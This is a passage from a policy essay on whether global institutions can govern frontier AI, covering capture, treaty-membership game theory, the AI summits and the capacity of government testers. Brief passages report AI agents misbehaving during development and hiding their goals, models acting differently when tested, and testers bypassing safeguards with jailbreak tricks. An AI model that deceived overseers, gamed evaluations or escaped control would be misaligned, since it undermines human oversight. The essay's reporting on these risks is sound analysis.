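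American and British officials supported the text anyway. According to The Record, the Americans said more countries would now act on US arrest warrants. The British said several states had already tried to "deny or dodge" their human rights obligations and that Britain would not cooperate with any country that ignored the safeguards. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

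Russia therefore set the agenda but did not control the text, though it did get a treaty that lends international respectability to surveillance powers. This evidence is reason to take the complaint seriously. But the treaty has safeguards because democracies that had opposed the talks took part and fought for them. If a coalition like Russia's opened negotiations on an AI treaty, an American boycott would remove one of the governments that argued hardest for those safeguards.

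### Cameras at the telecommunication union

The facial recognition episode in the Action Plan dates from 2019. That December, the *Financial Times* cited leaked documents in reporting that the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among those proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles.

ITU standards are voluntary, but governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy, especially if they lack the experts to write their own. A company that helps write a standard starts with products that already comply. Human rights lawyers objected that the drafts went beyond technical specifications and recommended uses for the cameras, a political choice that elected governments should make.

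This was not obviously capture. Companies from any country may join the ITU, and the Chinese ones followed its ordinary procedures. American companies have tended to focus on industry-led standards bodies. Chinese proposals that threatened something others cared about have usually met resistance. New IP, Huawei's 2019 plan to redesign the internet's basic protocol, failed at the ITU after European and American governments and engineers objected.

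China plans to keep using this route. Its July 2025 action plan for global AI governance calls for dialogue among national standards bodies and for work through international ones, according to ANSI (2025), which coordinates American standards. For catastrophic risk, the relevant standards would be those for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen or escape its developers' control. Nothing in the facial recognition case shows that China would want to weaken these. There it wanted to sell cameras, and it may well have wanted other governments to police their citizens as it does. China has a reason to want sound tests, because a model that helps terrorists is as dangerous to it as to any other country.

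### China's own organisation

China has also founded an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Venezuela, but also Indonesia and Brazil, both democracies. Iran, Sudan, Viet Nam, Brunei and Togo signed on 31 July, and WAICO had 38 members by mid-August. China is the only member with companies that build frontier AI.

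Caixin Global (2026) noted that WAICO stands outside the UN system. Guterres still went to Shanghai and welcomed it warmly. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

WAICO's rules are fair on paper. Each member has one vote on the council, which seeks consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority, and the organisation covers only civilian uses of AI. Anna Sytnik, a Russian specialist on the BRICS group of emerging economies, described these rules in the newspaper Kommersant in September 2026 but was not sure they would matter much. A minority of states control the models, computing power and data, and Sytnik, whose country is a founding member, asked whether WAICO would help developing countries turn their numbers into technological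 power or simply extend China's influence.

WAICO is still more of a plan than an institution. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, before any other member did, and Russia's government accepted it on 18 November. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by Xinhua, said China would now work to get the organisation running, focusing on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. Nobody has yet proposed that it inspect data centres or limit training runs.

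WAICO is a weak example of capture, because China built it, and better evidence of rivalry between China and the United States. ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported in August that Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both camps. A poor country that wants computing power and trained engineers will listen to whoever offers them. If the UN's AI bodies weaken because the United States ignores them, poor countries will have more reason to turn to Shanghai.

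### A vote that Russia and China lost

The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate people most often propose as a model for AI, provides evidence on the other side. Its board has 35 member states, including the United States, Russia and China. No member has a veto, and most resolutions pass if more members vote for them than against.

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligation to account for its nuclear material. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) gives the vote as 19 in favour and 3 against (China, Russia and Burkina Faso), with 11 abstentions. Paraguay and Venezuela did not vote. The board based its finding, the first such finding against Iran in about 20 years, on a report by the agency's own inspectors about undeclared material at several sites in Iran.

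Russia and China have repeatedly lost votes on Iran at the IAEA's Board of Governors. In June 2024 they were the only two members to oppose a censure of Iran, which passed with 20 votes, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*. In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, and only Niger voted with them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) added that Russian and Chinese vetoes made sanctions unlikely.

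The votes did little to restore inspections. Israel attacked Iran the day after the June 2025 finding, and the United States later joined in. After another critical resolution in November 2025, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections. Inspectors had still not regained access to key nuclear sites by September 2026, Gulf News reported. But authoritarian members failed to stop the agency from establishing that a friendly state had broken the rules. An AI body that worked the same way would be valuable, because Russia and China could not prevent a finding that a member state had hidden a training run.

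The June 2025 vote was not close either. Abstentions do not count, but the finding would have passed by 19 to 14 even if all 11 abstaining governments had voted against it. To defeat it, Russia and China would also have had to win over at least three of its 19 supporters.

### The fear of a body that is too strong

Peter Thiel worries about the reverse. He made his argument in an interview with Ross Douthat in June 2025 and in lectures in San Francisco that autumn. He often used religious language, calling a future world ruler the Antichrist, but his reasoning does not depend on the theology.

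Thiel concedes that technology since 1945 can end in catastrophe, through nuclear war, engineered disease or AI. Frightened people then look for a solution as large as the danger. His example is *One World or None*, a 1946 short film backed by American atomic scientists, whose title gives the choice. On this reasoning, the authority has to reach everywhere, because a single country or laboratory outside the system could cause the disaster. For AI, he says, that would mean controlling the world's computers and recording every keystroke. Such a government would have no rival to check it, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. Thiel therefore expects a would-be tyrant to win power by talking endlessly about catastrophe and promising peace and safety.

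The weakest step in Thiel's argument is that fear will lead to world government. People had excellent reasons to be afraid in 1946, when the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority whose penalties no country could veto. The Soviet Union refused. Eleven years later governments created the IAEA, which inspects only what its members agree to let it inspect. Thiel could answer that surveillance is far cheaper now. But when Douthat suggested that a tyrant heading a world government would want the kind of tools made by Palantir, Thiel's own company, Thiel did not have a very good reply.

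Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, makes the more careful argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Caplan asks why the totalitarian states of the twentieth century did not last. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China softened after Stalin and Mao died and their successors lost the will to continue as before. Nearby free countries also made it harder for such regimes to last, because the regimes' subjects could see that people elsewhere lived better, and rulers who shut out the world fell behind it.

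A totalitarian world government would face none of these pressures, because it would have no foreign enemies and no richer neighbours for its citizens to compare it with. New technology might remove the other weaknesses of totalitarian rule, for example by keeping a dictator alive much longer or exposing dissent early.

Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand at 5%, though he admits his numbers are guesswork. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries never falls, and rises to 25% if that number falls to one. He suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, so world government could do more harm than good even if it prevented other disasters.

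The figures deserve little weight, but the structure of the argument is sound. Caplan's objection concerns the number of countries, which an AI inspectorate would not change. On his own estimates, a world of about 190 states with a shared inspectorate is nearly as safe as one without it. A country that used a decisive lead in AI to dominate all the others would bring about the outcome he fears much more directly.

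### Weak and captured, or too powerful

Critics of global governance often warn of both capture and tyranny, as the US administration does when it complains of Chinese influence in UN bodies and also warns of tyranny. These dangers call for conflicting remedies, because strengthening a body so that China cannot steer it also makes it harder for anyone else to resist.

Someone worried about a weak, captured body would give it a permanent professional staff, weight votes towards the countries that build frontier AI, and let it decide by majority and punish members who obstruct it. Someone worried about tyranny would keep the body small and its budget low, give it no police of its own, let its mandate expire unless members renewed it, and protect each country's right to leave.

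The right to withdraw keeps a treaty from becoming a world government, but it also lets the most dangerous members leave. A member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

A sceptic can consistently fear both catastrophic AI and the capture of a global AI body. They could reasonably accept a body that can only publish reports, since states would have little reason to capture it and capture would do little harm. They could also refuse a body with the power to shut down data centres, which would be a much more attractive target and disastrous if captured. Under the MIRI draft treaty, China would help to run this stronger kind of body from the start. However, only the stronger kind could stop somebody from training a dangerous model.

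### Capture from other directions

Defenders of global governance can point out that the United States captures institutions too. In 2002 it forced out José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, two years after the members had re-elected him unanimously. American officials accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said they wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons ban, which would have sent inspectors there and weakened the case for war. The United States, which paid more than a fifth of the organisation's budget, called a special session of the members, who dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

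Companies can also capture a global body. Three were behind the facial recognition proposals, and a frontier AI body would depend on a handful of firms for much of its information. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty addresses a similar problem by requiring governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry. An AI treaty could copy part of that rule, but a regulator can more easily do without cigarette makers' advice than test a model without its developers' help.

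Voting rules can make capture harder. At the International Monetary Fund, votes roughly follow the size of each economy, and the most important decisions need 85% of them. The United States has about 16.5%, so it is the only country that can block those decisions alone. A similar American veto would protect an AI body from a bloc of small states, but other governments would call it American capture, with some justification.

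The Montreal Protocol has a fairer arrangement. Tightening its limits on ozone-depleting substances takes a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. An AI body could likewise require a majority of all its members and a separate majority of those with frontier AI companies. Neither a bloc of client states nor a group of rich ones could then pass a rule alone. But as long as only the United States and China had such companies, each could block any rule, so the safeguard against capture would bring back gridlock.

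A narrow mandate avoids much of this risk. The cybercrime convention alarmed human rights groups because it covers whatever each government defines as a serious crime. A body that only counted chips, or only tested whether models could help make biological weapons, would be of little use for censorship.

Inspectors with a narrow job can still serve a national government's interests. In the 1990s, a UN commission searched Iraq for banned weapons using experts on loan from national governments. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to spy on Saddam Hussein's government. Iraq had long made this accusation, and the reports gave it a propaganda victory. That December, the Security Council replaced the commission and required the new inspectors to be UN employees, so that they no longer worked for national governments.

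## Does wider membership mean weaker rules?

An institution can escape both gridlock and capture and still do little good if its members settle on a rule too weak to change anything. The complaint about such lowest-common-denominator rules is that they are only as strong as the least willing member allows. If that is right, inviting more states into an agreement on frontier AI makes the agreement worse. Political scientists and economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in fisheries and pollution. The number of members turns out to matter less than how they vote and what they get for joining.

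### The least enthusiastic state

In 1980 the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal proposed the law of the least ambitious program. It applies when states can manage a problem only if all the significant parties agree, each state cares only about its own gains, and they judge the proposal purely on its merits. Under those conditions, he wrote, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party" (quoted in Hovi and Sprinz, *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*).

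Suppose five states are negotiating how long companies must test a new frontier model before releasing it. The longest tests they would accept as a common rule are 90, 60, 45, 30 and 0 days. If all five must agree, the rule will require no testing. Without the most reluctant state, the other four can agree on 30 days, and the three willing to accept the longest tests can agree on 45. If each state releases one model, the pact of three requires the most testing in total, at 135 days, compared with 120 for the pact of four.

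Underdal knew that a reluctant state can be persuaded, paid or pressured into changing its position. He later added that only pivotal states, those an agreement cannot do without, have a real veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, came into force without the United States. So it matters which state wants 0 days. The others can ignore it if it has no AI companies, but if the leading companies are based there, a 45-day rule among three other countries leaves the most dangerous models untested.

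Hovi and Sprinz point out that the law applies only where members need unanimity, and that many international bodies vote by majority. But the law may apply more widely than formal rules suggest. In a database of environmental agreements they cite, unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of the rules states used in practice.

Even under unanimity, the weakest proposal doesn't always win. Suppose one state prefers a 60-day test and another prefers 30, but each would accept the other's figure over no rule. If they vote on 60 days first, the state that wants 30 can veto it, knowing that the other will then accept 30. If they vote on 30 days first, the state that wants 60 can do the same and get 60.

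Unanimity also protects an existing rule if the rule stays in force until states agree to change it. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions on Iraq in 1990. Once they were in place, any permanent member that wanted to keep them could veto their removal. A strict AI rule that required consensus would be hard to adopt but also hard to repeal.

### Why large pacts fall apart

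Underdal's law concerns how strict a rule will be. The economist Scott Barrett asked which states would join, given that outsiders enjoy many of the benefits without taking on the obligations. No world government can force a state into a treaty, so the treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) analyses such treaties with a simple linear model.

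In a simple model, ten identical states each choose whether to restrain their AI projects. Restraint lowers a state's own welfare by 10 units but makes the world safer, which is worth 3 units to every state, including itself. A state that restrains its projects is therefore 7 units worse off than if it had carried on, whatever the others do, so without a treaty none of them does it. If all ten do, each gains 30 units from safety and loses 10, for a net gain of 20.

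| Members of the pact | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 60 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 | 180 |
| 10 | 20 | – | 200 |

A pact of ten does not last, although it looks best. If one state leaves, it gets 27 instead of 20. The other nine could threaten to abandon restraint too, which would leave the defector with nothing. But each of them would then lose the 17 it still has, so they would not carry out the threat, and the defector knows it. Pacts of nine, eight, seven, six or five fail for the same reason.

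A pact of four is stable. If one member leaves, the remaining three would get −1 each by continuing, so they stop, and the defector falls from 2 to 0. No outsider wants to join, because a fifth member would get 5 instead of 12. The four members gain 2 each and the six outsiders gain 12 each, for a total of 80 out of a possible 200. In general, the size of the stable pact is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by its benefit to each state. Here, 10 divided by 3 is about 3.3, so the pact has four members.

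Pacts also shrink as restraint becomes more valuable. If one state's restraint were worth 6 to every state instead of 3, full cooperation would yield a total gain of 500, but only two states would stay in the pact and the total gain would be 100. If it were worth 1.05, all ten would stay, but they would gain only 5 in total. Barrett concluded that states can sustain a worldwide treaty only when the total gains from it are small.

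Barrett reached this result even though he assumed that states obey every treaty they sign. In his model, even perfect inspectors would add no members, because the problem is the states that never sign. Inspectors can help with cheating, which is the subject of much of the argument over AI treaties.

### Making membership worth having

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed a remedy that gives members a benefit outsiders cannot have. A group of countries would set a minimum price on carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff need not depend on the carbon emitted in making the goods, because its purpose is to make staying out expensive.

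A benefit of this kind changes Barrett's calculation. If membership brings a benefit worth 7, a state that leaves the pact of ten still saves 10 but loses 3 in safety and 7 in benefits, so it gains nothing. The calculation is the same for a pact of any size, so outsiders have no reason to stay out, and full membership holds as long as the benefit is worth at least 7. With a benefit of 6, each state would gain 1 by leaving. A penalty of 7 on outsiders would work just as well.

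Tariffs are a more credible threat than abandoning restraint because countries can profit from imposing modest ones. Nordhaus estimated that with a carbon price of $25 a ton and a 2% tariff, the United States would lose about $10 billion a year by staying out of a climate club that everyone else had joined. A later paper, *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, estimated that such a club would achieve 33 to 68% of the best possible cut in emissions, depending on whether the European Union started it alone, with the United States, or with the United States and China.

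Bourany (2024) found that bringing more countries into the club means lowering the carbon tax that members must charge, which is a milder form of the sceptics' complaint. The best club in Bourany's model still includes every country except Russia, so a somewhat weaker rule can be worthwhile if it brings in nearly every country.

No government has tried a club with real penalties. The Climate Club that the G7 launched in 2022 has none, and Nordhaus thought his version would require changes to international trade law. For AI, the obvious benefit to reserve for members is access to advanced chips. Amodei proposed trading them within an American-led coalition that excludes China, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

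### Where AI departs from the model

Barrett assumes that the states are identical, everyone can see which ones comply, and each one's restraint adds the same amount of safety. He admits that the first assumption is false even for pollution. The third assumption matters most for AI. If nine out of ten countries cut their emissions, the world gets about nine tenths of the benefit, but if one uncontrolled AI system could cause a catastrophe, restraint by nine countries might achieve very little while the tenth carried on.

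Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Suppose that each state still loses 10 by restraining itself but gains 30 only if all ten do so. A state that leaves the pact of ten now falls from 20 to 0, so the pact holds without any special benefit for members. But no smaller pact is worth having, since even nine members would each lose 10 and gain nothing.

This favors a universal agreement only if every government believes in the danger. A government that thinks the danger is a hoax expects to lose 10 and gain nothing by joining. It will stay out unless the others offer or threaten something worth at least 10, and if it stays out, they have no reason to continue. Under these assumptions, Underdal's law applies fully. In the safety-test example, a 45-day rule among three states does little to protect the world if a fifth state releases a catastrophic model after 0 days of testing.

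The truth probably lies between these two models. Each developer that slows down makes an accident somewhat less likely, or at least later, so even a partial agreement is useful. But it is much less useful if a developer close to the frontier stays out.

In Barrett's model, a state that leaves an agreement gains only by avoiding the cost of restraint, but a state that kept building AI while its rivals paused might also gain military superiority over them. If it valued that superiority at 20, membership would have to be worth 27 to keep it in, far more than any plausible trade benefit. Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" implies a similarly high value. But a government that expected to lose control of its own AI might restrain itself even if nobody else did.

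Only one difference makes agreement easier: few states matter. The companies that build frontier AI are concentrated in the United States and China, and in Barrett's model two states can always sustain full cooperation. The pact would have to grow as other countries caught up, but by then its founders could reward countries for joining and penalize those that stayed out.

### The Paris statement

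The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, are a rough test of whether wider membership weakens the agreed text. Britain limited that first meeting to 100 people representing 30 countries. The meeting's declaration had 29 signatories, including the United States and China, and warned that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

France's summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, was far larger. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, more than 1,000 participants came from over 100 countries, which made consensus much more difficult. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They promised to make AI safe and trustworthy, narrow the gap between countries with and without the technology, and reduce its environmental impact. The few concrete steps were a platform for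 AI in the public interest, a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, and more work on energy use. CSIS noted that safety had almost disappeared from the official documents, and Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration. Britain found it too weak. A spokesperson said it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Washington gave no official reason, but CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to diversity, inclusivity and the environment. Vance's speech fits that account. He said that trust between countries needed "international regulatory regimes", but he wanted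 ones that would foster AI instead of strangling it, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

Some observers doubted the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, found it hard to see exactly what the government objected to. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration. When a member of the House of Lords asked about the refusal that July, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated the explanation about clarity and security almost word for word, and added that Britain had signed other agreements on cybersecurity and sustainability at the summit.

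If the British reason was sincere, Underdal's law explains only part of what happened in Paris. The law ranks proposals only by how ambitious they are. The Paris statement contained little on security, which Britain wanted covered, and a lot on subjects that the Trump administration disliked. A large meeting can produce a weak text by adding topics until every participant's concern is mentioned, even if nobody vetoes a stronger rule.

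A year later in New Delhi, 86 countries, this time including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed another declaration, as did two international organisations. It contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The Trump administration totally rejected global governance of AI but was willing to sign a text that required nothing of it.

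This sequence imperfectly fits the complaint that wider membership means weaker rules. France chose to focus its summit on investment and adoption, and might have done so with only 30 countries attending. The Bletchley declaration addressed catastrophic risk more directly, but it was not binding either.

### The Hiroshima code

The G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada, with the European Union taking part) is a better test of whether small groups write stronger rules. All its members are democracies and most are military allies, so authoritarian states could not have weakened what it wrote. In October 2023, five months after a summit in Hiroshima, G7 leaders published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

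The small group clearly did better here, because its 11-point code is more specific than anything the Paris signatories agreed on. Under the code, developers should test their models before and after release, protect them from theft, report what the models can do, and share information about incidents. The risks they should look for include help with making biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves.

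But the code is voluntary. Since 2025 the OECD has published reports in which companies describe how they follow it, but nobody checks those reports against what the companies do, and a company that ignores the code faces no penalty. When the G7 agreed on the code, the European Union was finishing a binding AI law, while the United States and Japan preferred voluntary commitments. A voluntary code was what all of them could accept, as we would expect from Underdal's law even among friendly governments.

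The European Union, with 27 members, then passed the binding law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and lets regulators fine them. The EU could do this with almost four times as many countries as the G7 because its governments can pass such laws by a qualified majority, and because companies want to sell to its customers. Hovi and Sprinz, and Nordhaus, describe these two ways to keep rules strong as membership grows. Few other groups of states have accepted so much majority rule, so the EU shows that a large group can pass strong rules but is weaker evidence that others will.

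### Agreements that grew stricter

Defenders of global governance reply that a weak agreement can be strengthened later. The best example is again the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The 1985 framework treaty that preceded it contained no binding cuts, and the protocol itself at first required only a halving of CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

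They also kept adding chemicals to the list. Unlike tightening an existing limit, adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 1990 they added two industrial solvents, and in 1992 they added the HCFCs that many companies had adopted in place of CFCs. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, they agreed to cut HFCs, a later substitute that does not harm ozone but warms the climate. The United States and China have both ratified it.

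The treaty's membership grew at the same time, from 24 countries on the first day to every member of the UN. The founders used much the same tools as Nordhaus's club. They banned trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and Barrett credits the threat of this ban with deterring free-riders. In 1990 they also created a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. China and India, which had stayed out, joined within two years.

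Barrett gives a less flattering reason for this success. The benefits of banning CFCs were so much larger than the costs that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country adopted one. The hard part was bringing in poorer countries and preventing factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. AI resembles this case only if the governments of the leading countries come to think that unrestrained development is bad for them whatever their rivals do, and few of them have said so.

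Weak agreements do not always improve. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors after more than 50 years. The 1992 climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol five years later, but Barrett noted that Kyoto had nothing like the Montreal Protocol's trade sanctions to deter free-riders, and the United States never ratified it. AI summit declarations have so far become vaguer about danger as more countries have signed.

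### Unequal terms

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, avoided settling for the weakest rule every state would accept by setting different rules for nuclear and non-nuclear states. Any state that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep its arsenal. All other members promised never to acquire one and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, the nuclear states promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to pursue disarmament in good faith.

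Washington and Moscow wrote much of the treaty together at the height of the Cold War. They could agree because neither wanted more nuclear states and the treaty required little of them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Today nine do, and all but a handful of states have joined the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did. Other policies, such as America's promises to defend its allies, also helped limit the spread, but a rule that bound superpowers and small states equally would probably have been far weaker.

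The treaty also became stricter, though only for the states that agreed. In 1991 inspectors found that Iraq, a member, had been running a secret weapons programme at undeclared sites. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a tougher set of inspections. Most members have accepted them, but Iran signed the agreement to allow them and never ratified it.

An AI agreement could also be unequal. Countries without frontier companies might accept inspections of their data centres and promise not to build the most capable models, in exchange for cheap access to those models and a share of the profits. Many governments might agree, since they have little prospect of building such models.

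An AI treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would restrain the wrong countries. The nuclear treaty's strictest obligations fall on states without nuclear weapons, while the five with recognised arsenals made only a vague promise to disarm, which they have interpreted loosely. The companies most likely to lose control of a frontier AI model are in the countries that would keep their privileges under a similar treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals through separate treaties with each other, beginning in 1972. If the comparison holds, the two leading AI powers would also have to negotiate the most important limits between themselves.

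## Do global institutions know enough about AI?

A global AI body with fair voting rules, honest members and strict limits could still fail if nobody on its staff could tell whether a company was obeying those limits. Critics doubt that the UN has that skill. In February 2026 the American delegate to the General Assembly called its new scientific panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The complaint about competence is fair if it means the skill to test frontier AI. But even the best-equipped governments cannot yet do the whole job, and many of the experts work for the companies.

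### What an overseer needs

Overseers need to see models before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checks on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the agents misbehaved much earlier in development. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Some dangers depend on how a company monitors its models, which outsiders can't learn by examining the model alone.

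They also need people who can bring out a model's full abilities. An unskilled tester may report that a model cannot write a working cyberattack when it only lacked the right tools. Computing power matters for a similar reason. If a model succeeds at something once in a hundred attempts, a tester with only enough computing power for ten attempts will miss it about nine times out of ten.

Such people are expensive to hire. Britain's testing institute has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, which is generous for a civil servant, but Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

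Testers who check AI models for biological or nuclear weapons risks need security clearance, since some of the relevant knowledge is secret. They must also protect what the companies show them. METR (2026) disclosed two near-misses. In March 2026 attackers stole a key to METR's accounts for public models and ran up a large bill, and in May others probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes it lost nothing sensitive. A global body holding the secrets of both American and Chinese companies would attract much more skilled hackers.

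Finally, if a treaty limits training, overseers need a way to check what the chips inside a data centre are doing, and nobody has one yet.

### The UN's scientists

The UN panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the applications, and Guterres proposed the final list. The United States did not force a vote when the Assembly created the panel in August 2025. Six months later it demanded a vote on the members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side.

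Ukraine and Tunisia abstained, and Ukraine complained that the expert Russia nominated helped to run a large state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour but urged the members to publish rules for how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.

Guterres has said the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to let every government take part on an equal footing, whatever its technical capacity (AP, 2026). The panel's first report, the *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, suited that aim. It covers seven subjects, including security, the economy, human rights and child safety. The panel's members warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities, and that by the time the evidence was clear it might be too late to act. A ministry without AI specialists could learn a lot from the report, but the report would not help much in deciding whether a particular model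 was safe to release.

The panel's narrower September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and published research, so it depended on what others had chosen to reveal. The members thought the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, but they were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. They gave no probabilities or recommendations.

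One good argument for a global body is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern, so somebody has to collect them. Collecting them takes much less technical skill than testing a model, and the UN could probably learn to do it.

The panel's independence is also in dispute. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed the companies it assessed, and the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such conflicts are hard to avoid because few people understand frontier AI, and many of them have worked with the companies or taken money from the same donors.

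### Government testers

The British government has the strongest public team. It started what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100 million. The institute has since hired more than 100 technical staff, who work with the intelligence agencies and can use national supercomputers. In December 2025 the institute reported that it had tested more than 30 models in two years and had found a way around the safeguards of every one. Some safeguards had become harder to beat, taking experts hours instead of minutes.

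The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. That September, its staff reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when they used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

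In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits both institutes with finding weaknesses that it then fixed. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants CAISI at the centre of federal testing because American states lack the expertise and the access to classified systems. A single federal tester would also spare the company from having to deal with fifty state ones, but the argument about expertise is sound, and it applies even more strongly to most of the UN's members.

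Both institutes have relied on companies to grant them access. The European Union has more legal power. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand access to the most powerful models sold in Europe, including their source code, and to fine developers that refuse. The office has more than 125 staff, though not all of them are technical. It is the best evidence that an international institution can acquire skill and authority, but its powers depend on the model being on the European market, so they may not cover a dangerous model that an American company used only internally.

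In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States linked their AI safety institutes in an international network. China was not a founding member and launched its own counterpart to these institutes in Paris the following February.

The network's members have learned more from their joint tests about how to test AI models than about how dangerous the models are. They practised on Meta's Llama 3.1 in late 2024. In the next exercise, led by Japan and Singapore, they asked two other freely downloadable models the same questions in ten languages. The models' safeguards varied with the language, and the AI programs that graded the answers sometimes disagreed with human graders. In 2025 the members turned to AI agents, testing whether they leaked private data, assisted fraud or could hack. The results depended partly on the testers'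 choices, such as how many attempts they gave an agent.

This matters because two countries cannot enforce a common limit if their laboratories get different results when they test the same model. The exercises also show that this work is at an early stage. The institutes were still learning to get consistent results on models that anyone could download, while companies tested much stronger ones in private.

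### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent evaluators have recently gone further than governments by working inside the companies. Amodei made this the first of the three steps in the September essay, and Altman promised the same kind of access on 12 September. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord at the White House covering internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

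Anthropic moved first. *Anthropic lets independent researchers look 'under the hood'* (Syzov, 2026) reported in October that six METR researchers now have company laptops, desks and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove information in certain agreed categories, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

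The first results came on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because AI that improves AI could make dangerous abilities arrive suddenly. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what it meant.

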